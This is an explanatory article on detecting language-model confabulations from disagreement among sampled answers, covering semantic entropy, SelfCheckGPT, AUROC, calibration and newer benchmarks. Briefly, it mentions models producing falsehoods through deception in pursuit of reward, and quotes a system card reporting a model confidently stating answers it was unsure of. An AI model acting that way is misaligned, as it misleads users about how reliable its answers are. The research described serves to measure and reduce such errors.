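# Disagreement among sampled answers as evidence that language models can detect their own confabulations

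## What confabulation is, and what the detectors are said to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce specific, plausible statements that are false. Often the false statement changes when someone asks the same question again. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, all of them wrong. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), details a test of this kind. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Its three replies were 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The true date is in the autumn.

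A program can flag a model's likely errors without looking anything up by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers disagree. A model asked ten times for the capital of France, for example, will give nearly the same answer each time. Such detectors work well enough that some researchers conclude the model had the information it needed to say "I don't know", but its way of answering did not use it. This is a much stronger claim than that the detectors work, and some terms need defining before anyone can test it.

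### How one question gets several answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of these:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Sampling means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, one token at a time. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines each draw, so changing the seed can change the answer to the same question.

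A user normally sees one sampled answer, which is very little evidence of how widely the model's answers vary. If a model puts 90% of its probability on a single date, three sampled answers will all differ less than 3% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over the days of the year, they will all differ more than 99% of the time. A user who asks once gets a date in either case, perhaps in the same confident format.

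Language models are trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, by training on a very large collection of it. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards responses that earn a high score. The trained model has an output policy, which is its settled way of turning a question into a response, including whether it answers, hedges or abstains (declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

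A language model assigns a probability to "I don't know" as it does to any other text. If a model gives it 2% and spreads the other 98% evenly over 365 dates, it will name a date in 49 out of 50 runs on average, even though it gives no date a higher probability than any other.

Models differ a great deal in how often they abstain, even when they get about the same number of questions right. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its newer model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

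Some current models abstain very readily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. A model that refused every question would score zero, so the rate reflects a model's policy on abstaining and is little evidence of how much the model knows. A different model, Claude Fable 5.1, has the highest accuracy, 68%.

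### Wrong and arbitrary

People use "hallucination" for almost any false output. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrower term "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper's example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation of the same protein.

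In the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes a practical test for confabulation, which is to ask the question again with a different seed and see whether the meaning of the answer changes. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Sampling consistency is the degree to which repeated answers to one question agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, the group's own measure, is the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the answers after grouping those that mean the same thing.

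In the sotorasib case, unlike the birthday case, some of the runs are right. By the definition, only the G12D answers are confabulations. But the G12C answers come from the same distribution, so a user who gets one is right by luck. A detector that measures disagreement scores the question as a whole, so it will flag the correct answers along with the confabulated ones.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from several other kinds of error. One is a wrong answer that the model gives every time the question is repeated, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Another is deception in pursuit of reward. If training has favoured a particular falsehood, the model may produce it reliably, and its sampled answers will then show no disagreement. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, where the model applies the same bad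 method on every run. They think it is unhelpful to group all these mechanisms under one word, and they do not claim that their method guarantees factual accuracy.

An error can have a systematic cause and still produce varying answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned either 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The correct answer is 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute letter-counting errors to models representing text as tokens, which are poorly suited to the task. The definition of confabulation relies on a symptom, changing answers, but it excludes some errors because of their causes, which a detector that only compares answers cannot observe.

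### Ranking answers, and putting a number on them

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose a detector gives suspicion scores to five answers. The two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

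That would be a good result by published standards. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROC values and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and abstains on its most suspect answers until its error rate falls to 5%. The model must discard 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85.

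Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors, which lowers these scores for detectors built on disagreement. A detector that caught every confabulation could therefore still score well below 1, so they call their results a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 80% confidence to 50 answers and 40 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 25 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Weather forecasting is the standard comparison. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time.

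A model can have either property without the other. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Conversely, a model might give five right answers with a confidence of 0.99 and five wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95. Its AUROC is 1, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 97% and half its answers are wrong.

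Something close to this happens in practice. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had models answer a question, then asked them whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the confidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, got 53% of the questions right on the trivia set TriviaQA. Its confidence ranked the answers tolerably, with an AUROC of 0.775. The confidence figures themselves were off by about 41 percentage points on average. (That number is the expected calibration error: sort the answers by confidence into ten equal groups, compare average confidence with the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps.)

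Agreement among samples is even harder to justify reading as a probability. With three samples, the share that give the most common answer can only be one third, two thirds or one, and two thirds does not mean a 67% chance of being right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Order is also mostly what matters for abstention. Anyone with a set of questions and known answers can find a sensible cut-off by trial and adjust bad confidence figures in the same way, but no adjustment that keeps the order can fix a bad ranking.

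### The claim and its four links

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reported that large models could propose an answer and then estimate, with encouraging accuracy, the probability that it was true. Models could also learn to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one, though these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Farquhar and colleagues go further, writing that the success of semantic entropy suggests that models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than the earlier paper argued, but that "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

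Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for a method that showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true. The team also tested 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, and semantic entropy again did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. In both tests, the spread of a model's answers was a better guide to its errors than the model's own judgment of whether they were true. The averages come from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by present standards, and the team noted that asking the model seemed to work better as models got larger.

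"Know" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. Without it, the claim is that the information a model needs in order to abstain is available to it, and that its output policy does not use it. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Disagreement among sampled answers predicts error.
2. The signal exists inside the model, and not only in an observer's tally.
3. The output policy fails to act on the signal.
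4. The output policy could act on it.

An AUROC measures how well disagreement predicts error, but it doesn't show whether the signal is present within a single run or only in the comparison between runs. A detector runs the model ten times and compares the results, while each run has no access to the others. However, the model computes its probabilities afresh in every run, so the spread of possible answers might well leave a trace there. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Even if a probe finds a trace, it may reflect uncertainty rather than error. Yona and colleagues think a model can register its own uncertainty, but argue that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from its internal states.

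Showing that an output policy fails to act on the signal requires comparing the model's output with an independent measure of how uncertain it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes this pattern, reporting "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer about which it was unsure. That description makes sense only if something other than the answer reveals the uncertainty.

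The claim that a policy could act on the signal requires a model that answers once, with no second answer to compare against, to be capable of declining the questions on which its answers would have scattered. A system built around the model can act on the signal without the model having this ability. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer a question twice, had the same model judge whether the two answers were consistent, and recorded an abstention if they were not. Errors fell for all four models, and so did the number of correct answers. But the surrounding program repeated the question and declined to answer, while the model's ordinary way of answering did not change.

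## How disagreement among samples is turned into an error score

A detector needs a way to distinguish a change of fact from a change of wording. This is easy when the sampled answers give a person's birthday, but harder when they are biographies, because ten biographies of the same person may not share a single complete sentence even if every fact in them agrees. How well disagreement seems to predict error depends a good deal on how the detector makes this distinction.

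### Checking a model's text against its other attempts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector that uses only the text a model produces. They had GPT-3, then one of the strongest models available, write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, most of them people. For each subject, they generated one main passage with the randomness turned off and 20 more at temperature 1. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it draws each token. At 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token.

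The detector then scores every sentence of the main passage. The less support a sentence has in the other 20 passages, the higher its score. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring support:

- Find the most similar sentence in each sample with BERTScore, an automatic similarity measure, average the similarities and subtract the result from 1.
- Write multiple-choice questions from the main passage, answer them from that passage and from each sample, and count the mismatches.
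- Build a simple word-frequency model from the samples and look up the sentence's rarest token. A surname that turns up in only one passage gets a high score.
- Run an entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, and average the probability of contradiction over the samples.
- Ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, count "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and average. If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support the sentence, it scores 0.75.

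Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The team scored the detectors on finding these sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 73 out of 100, matching the percentage of sentences with errors. The variant that asks a language model scored 93.4, and the one that uses an entailment model scored 92.5. The other three variants scored between 82.0 and 85.6, below the 87.5 achieved without extra samples by using GPT-3's own probability for the least likely token in the sentence. On this measure, comparing samples beat the token-probability method only when the comparison was good at judging meaning.

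The team also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This hardly changed the best variant's score for finding false sentences (93.6), so GPT-3's other attempts were nearly as useful for that task as a short piece of true text. The true text helped more with ranking whole passages by accuracy, raising the correlation with human scores from 0.78 to 0.86.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) studied invented references, which are easy to verify. They asked each of six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer-science topics, then searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. By this count, GPT-4 invented 47% of its 1,000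 titles and GPT-3 invented 74%.

The method borrows from police interviews, where detectives ask witnesses open questions separately. A program asks the model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the referenced work. The same model then compares the answers in pairs and estimates how much the author lists overlap, from 0 to 100%. If the average overlap is low, the method classifies the reference as probably invented.

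For GPT-4, this score separated invented titles from real ones with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the reference existed, and counting the yeses, worked about as well (0.887 with the best wording). On ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking whether the reference existed. None of the checks worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

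Some invented titles passed the check. GPT-4 made up the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also flag a real title as invented when the model never learned who wrote it.

Agrawal and colleagues argued that if a model can identify its own fabrications, the problem may stem from how it generates text rather than from its training, since it already has enough information to fabricate less. This is an early version of the four-link claim, and their AUROC figures are evidence only for the first link, that disagreement predicts error.

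### Semantic entropy, step by step

Author lists are easier to compare than ordinary answers, which can be worded differently and mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris gives 0.33, which reflects the model's uncertainty much better.

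Farquhar and colleagues developed this into the version that later benchmarks usually take as their reference. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. (Each draw leaves out very unlikely tokens, so the samples slightly understate the true spread.) The team also takes one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and this is the answer they grade as right or wrong.
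2. Group the answers by two-way entailment. Two answers go together if each follows from the other, given the question. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes this judgment. The program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

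Step 3 has a complication. A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because it multiplies more numbers together. The team therefore replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a fix they describe as having some empirical success but little theoretical justification. For an answer $s$ with $N$ tokens:

$$\tilde P(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

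These adjusted values no longer behave like probabilities, so the group totals have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If $C_k$ is the $k$-th group, then

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} \tilde P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_k P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x).$$

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. A discrete version of the score needs only counts of answers. If $n_k$ of the $M$ samples fall in group $k$, then $P(C_k \mid x)$ is $n_k/M$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

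The discrete version is easy to work by hand. Suppose that ten answers to the question about Kalai's birthday split into five for 3 July, three for 15 June and two for 1 January. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33. If all ten agree it is zero, whether or not the date they agree on is right. Ten different dates would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and ten samples can never give more than that. A model that really spread its probability evenly over 365 days would have a true entropy of 5.90. For flagging errors this underestimate hardly matters, since 2.30 already puts the question at the top of the list.

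### Breaking long answers into questions

Grouping by meaning makes little sense for a whole biography, because two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others. Regenerating the text one sentence at a time doesn't work either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a new version of a sentence might cover the person's family where the original covered their profession, and a detector would count that as disagreement.

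The method scores a passage by turning its claims back into questions. A language model lists the separate factual claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. The researchers report that writing well-aimed questions is the hardest step and causes most of the procedure's errors.

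GPT-4 often declined to answer these short questions, even though they were about claims from a biography it had just written. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the entropy to its maximum. GPT-4's score therefore reflects abstention as well as disagreement. The paper's description of the method gives no count of these abstentions.

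### The results from 2024

The main test ran six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, and the average AUROC of 0.790 is taken over these 30 combinations. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary math word problems, with 400 test questions from each. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

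Plain entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, had an average AUROC of 0.691. Most of semantic entropy's advantage over older measures of spread therefore came from grouping answers by meaning. P(True), the self-assessment method mentioned earlier, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training and scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

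The team also reported rejection accuracy, which is the share of the remaining answers that are right after the system refuses the questions with the highest scores. This is closer to what a user would notice. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the system refuses the 20 with the highest scores, of which 15 were wrong and 5 right. The model is then right on 55 of the remaining 80, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 69%, but the user loses five right answers. Averaging over all possible cut-offs gives a single figure, but that figure depends heavily on the model's original accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare detectors across models.

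For the biographies, the team chose 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but not much other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in GPT-4's texts about them, 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) here too. Its rejection accuracy was also higher until the system had refused about 20% of the claims, after which P(True) did slightly better. With only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of around 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.09, and claims from the same biography aren't independent.

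### When the grouping or the grading is wrong

The error score depends on a language model's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage. Even at that accuracy, errors accumulate because a single question takes many comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, nine of them have to match the first. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a mistake, the program would find false disagreement in 37% of such cases. Real mistakes are not independent and probably cluster on awkward phrasings, so the true rate should be lower.

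In one example from Farquhar and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 70B was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three further samples they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in separate groups. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats, nearly twice that of a nine-to-one split. The detector flagged the answer even though it was correct every time.

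A looser rule would fix this case. The team used one for the biographies, merging two answers if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But this rule can hide real disagreement. If "in 1998" is the first member of a group, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can join it, although they contradict each other. How finely a detector should divide answers depends on what the person asking wants to know, which the entailment model has no access to.

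The grading of answers has similar problems. In the main experiments GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The team checked its verdicts against human judgment and found it the best of the automatic graders they tried, but no automatic grader is perfect. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their effect is easy to work out. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and $b$ the share marked right that are really wrong. The measured value is then

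$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5).$$

With 5% of each pile misplaced, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.77. With 12% misplaced, it comes out as 0.73.

Rates like these do occur. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For short factual questions, they marked an answer right if it contained the text of the reference answer. They checked these marks by hand and found that more than 95% were correct for English and more than 88% for the other languages.

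Random grading mistakes make a detector look worse than it is, but mistakes that correlate with the detector's score can make it look better. In the BSkyB example, a grader as strict as the grouping step would have marked "1 October 1998" wrong because it doesn't mean the same as "1998". The detector's high score for that answer would have counted as a successful detection, even though the model made no error. It is hard to tell how often this happens without regrading the answers by hand.

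### How the method does in newer tests

The 0.790 figure comes from models released in 2023, and newer tests mostly give lower values. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with the same five samples per question for every method that needs them. The table shows some of its AUROC values for question answering, averaged over eight datasets.

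| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment model) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-assessment of one answer | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Classifier on internal activations (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

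Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the tokens of its answer. It requires no extra samples, and here it beats semantic entropy on all four models.

A lack of signal in the samples can't fully explain semantic entropy's poor result, because SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and did better every time. The difference was large in mathematics, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is no better than guessing, while SelfCheckGPT had 0.81.

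The grouping step is probably the cause. Li and colleagues told the models to think step by step on mathematics questions, so each sample was a full written solution. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) explain that such texts are hard to group because two solutions can share most of their steps and end with different numbers, or take different routes to the same number. If no two solutions entail each other, every sample forms its own group, and the score barely reflects whether the final answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by asking for a single brief sentence, even for their mathematics questions.

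Other differences in set-up probably lowered the scores too. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and a different entailment model. They weight each sample by its likelihood but mention no correction for length, and without one a single short answer can get nearly all the weight. Two of their eight question sets are multiple choice. They describe replacing an answer such as "B" with the text of option B for SelfCheckGPT but not for semantic entropy, and an entailment model can do little with bare letters. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and left abstentions out of the calculation.

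Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, got better results from semantic entropy on short factual questions, although they used it as the baseline for their own method. On Qwen3 8B it had an AUROC of 0.696 for English trivia and 0.716 for a set of Chinese questions. On ERNIE-21B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the figures were 0.751 and 0.774. For recent open models of moderate size, 0.70 to 0.77 on short factual questions seems a fairer estimate than the 0.79 of 2024 or the 0.59 in the table.

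In the table, both methods that compare samples did worse on the Qwen3 models than on Llama 3.1 8B, while self-assessment did better. The set-up doesn't obviously explain this. Two model families are too few to show a trend, but it would matter if wrong answers from newer models varied less between samples.

Cherif (2026) reports a more extreme result in *HalluScan*. On four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif's explanation is that these models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrase their answers in varied ways when they are right. That may be so, but the evidence is thin. The study covers only 600 answers, a third of them to questions from TruthfulQA, which was written to elicit popular misconceptions. The models got about 93% of those wrong, leaving about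 14 right answers for comparison. With five samples, the counting version of semantic entropy can also take only seven values, so many answers tie.

Consistency checks also do worse on hard mathematics than on biographies. Muhammed and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attempt 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. About 86% of the graded solutions contained errors. The detectors they tested were good at flagging wrong solutions but poor at recognising correct ones, and training detectors on mathematics did not fix this.

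Datta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on internal activations outperformed both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy across the languages they tested. However, they used the word-frequency version of SelfCheckGPT, one of the weaker of the original five. The classifiers were also trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, and did poorly when trained on English and tested on another language. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar weakness when they changed the dataset. A detector that needs no training may therefore be the safer choice for unfamiliar questions, even if a trained one does better on familiar ones.

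None of these benchmarks includes a leading model of 2026. The largest open models in them have about 70 billion parameters, and the strongest closed model is GPT-4o.

### Fewer samples, and scores from inside the model

Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of computation, and several researchers have tried to use fewer. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate the true semantic entropy with Bayesian methods. Their estimator allows for meanings that have not yet appeared among the samples. It also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as the sampled answers that express it. If the first sample has a probability of 0.9, for example, all other meanings together have a probability of at most 0.1, so the entropy must be low.

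Ciosek and colleagues' method gets useful information from even one sample, whereas a score based on counting groups is always zero for a single sample. Their program keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC.

Ma and colleagues keep the sampling and grouping but change the score. A model computes a raw number, or logit, for each possible next token, then rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The rescaling removes information about how large the logits were overall. Their score, Semantic Energy, averages the logits of the tokens in a group's answers, on the theory that low values indicate a subject on which the model had little training. It raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 in the four comparisons.

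Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples for a question fall into one group, so its AUROC on such questions is 0.5 by construction. Semantic Energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on them. That is weak, but it suggests that a model's outputs contain information about its errors beyond whether the samples agree.

### How far an AUROC near 0.8 supports the first link

The first link, between disagreement and error, is well supported on average. Several teams, using different models, questions and scoring rules, have found that answers that change from run to run are more often wrong. The exceptions mostly come from very small models or from long solutions that the grouping step handles badly. An AUROC of 0.79 over thousands of questions is much too high to be due to chance.

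Using the score to decide when to abstain, though, loses many correct answers, as Yona and colleagues simulated. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.79. If the refusal threshold is set so that 20% of right answers score above it, the system catches about 185 of the 300 wrong answers and withholds 140 right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 30% to 17%. That reduction would be useful in many settings, but the model would have answered 43% of the refused questions correctly.

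An AUROC also can't show how a detector's failures are distributed. If 58% of a model's wrong answers are confabulations that the detector ranks above every right answer, and the other 42% are consistent errors whose scores are distributed exactly like those of right answers, the overall AUROC is $0.58 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$. A detector that is moderately good at catching every kind of error could have the same AUROC. The samples in the first case contain all the information needed to abstain on confabulations but none about the other errors, while those in the second contain some information about every error but not enough to be sure of any.

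## Why disagreement tracks lack of knowledge

A base model is trained only to raise the probability of the text that actually comes next. A confident guess incurs a large loss when it is wrong, which explains much of why the model's answers vary when it lacks the facts, even though nobody trains it to vary them.

The training loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model has learned nothing about a person, spreading its probability for their birthday evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.90 nats, whichever date is true. Putting 95% on one arbitrary date and dividing the rest evenly among the others gives a loss near zero if that date is right and 8.89 nats if it is wrong. The date is wrong 364 times in 365, so the average loss is 8.87 nats, and the model would lower it by spreading the probability evenly instead. If the model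 has learned the date, concentrating probability on it gives a lower loss than spreading it evenly.

Most questions fall between these extremes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) develops and tests an account of the general case.

### Semantic confidence and semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but look only at the largest group, whose share of the samples is the model's semantic confidence. When ten answers split five, three and two, as in the earlier birthday example, the semantic confidence is 0.5. A model is semantically calibrated if these shares match its accuracy across a set of questions, so that top answers with 50% of the samples are right half the time.

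### The argument from training loss

The argument has three steps. The first is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement in its loss. Collect the questions on which the top answer has share $c$, and let $a$ be the fraction of them on which it is right. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^t$ and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

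$$\Delta L(t) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\right) - a\,t.$$

The slope of this curve at $t=0$ is $c-a$. If the share and the accuracy differ, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss, and the best adjustment brings the share to $a$. In the paper's example, a model has 70% confidence on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Cutting its confidence to 60% lowers its loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove a version for models that are only approximately calibrated.

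The loss here is measured on fresh text, so memorising the training data does not reduce it. They point out that developers of language models watch this loss and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care about the number of classification errors, and some of those classifiers end up badly overconfident.

The second step assumes that training makes all the improvements that are easy to learn. This assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require training to find the best possible model. An earlier theorem partly supports it by showing that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, the best network of a slightly larger size has nothing left to gain from them. But nobody has proved that this is true of real language models after training.

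The third step concerns when the adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. An answer about the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To make answers that mean Paris slightly less likely, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to give such an answer, both before it starts writing and after each possible opening. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates would need only a small extra circuit to compute the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that a model will easily learn it in training.

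Together, these steps lead to the conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

The conjecture applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. It also covers only the largest group of answers. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer would require a much larger family of adjustments, which they don't expect models to learn in training. Semantic entropy depends on all the groups, so the conjecture supports it less directly than it supports a score based on the largest group's share.

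### Testing it on base and post-trained models

The experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (elementary word problems), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The team asked the models to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out its steps before answering. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and ran more than 650 evaluations.

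Nearly all the base models, including ones with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. This fits the theory, because a model with less knowledge can stay calibrated if its sampled answers vary more.

Qwen3-8B's results on OpenMathInstruct illustrate the pattern. The figures are smoothed expected calibration errors, where 0 means perfect calibration.

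| Style of answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

The 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions gave similar figures. The 0.947 needs some caution. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so this model's short answers must have been nearly unanimous and wrong about 95% of the time. Qwen models often reasoned step by step even when told to give only the answer, and the team discarded short-style replies to mathematics questions if they were longer than about 15 characters, so the remaining replies may not be typical of the model.

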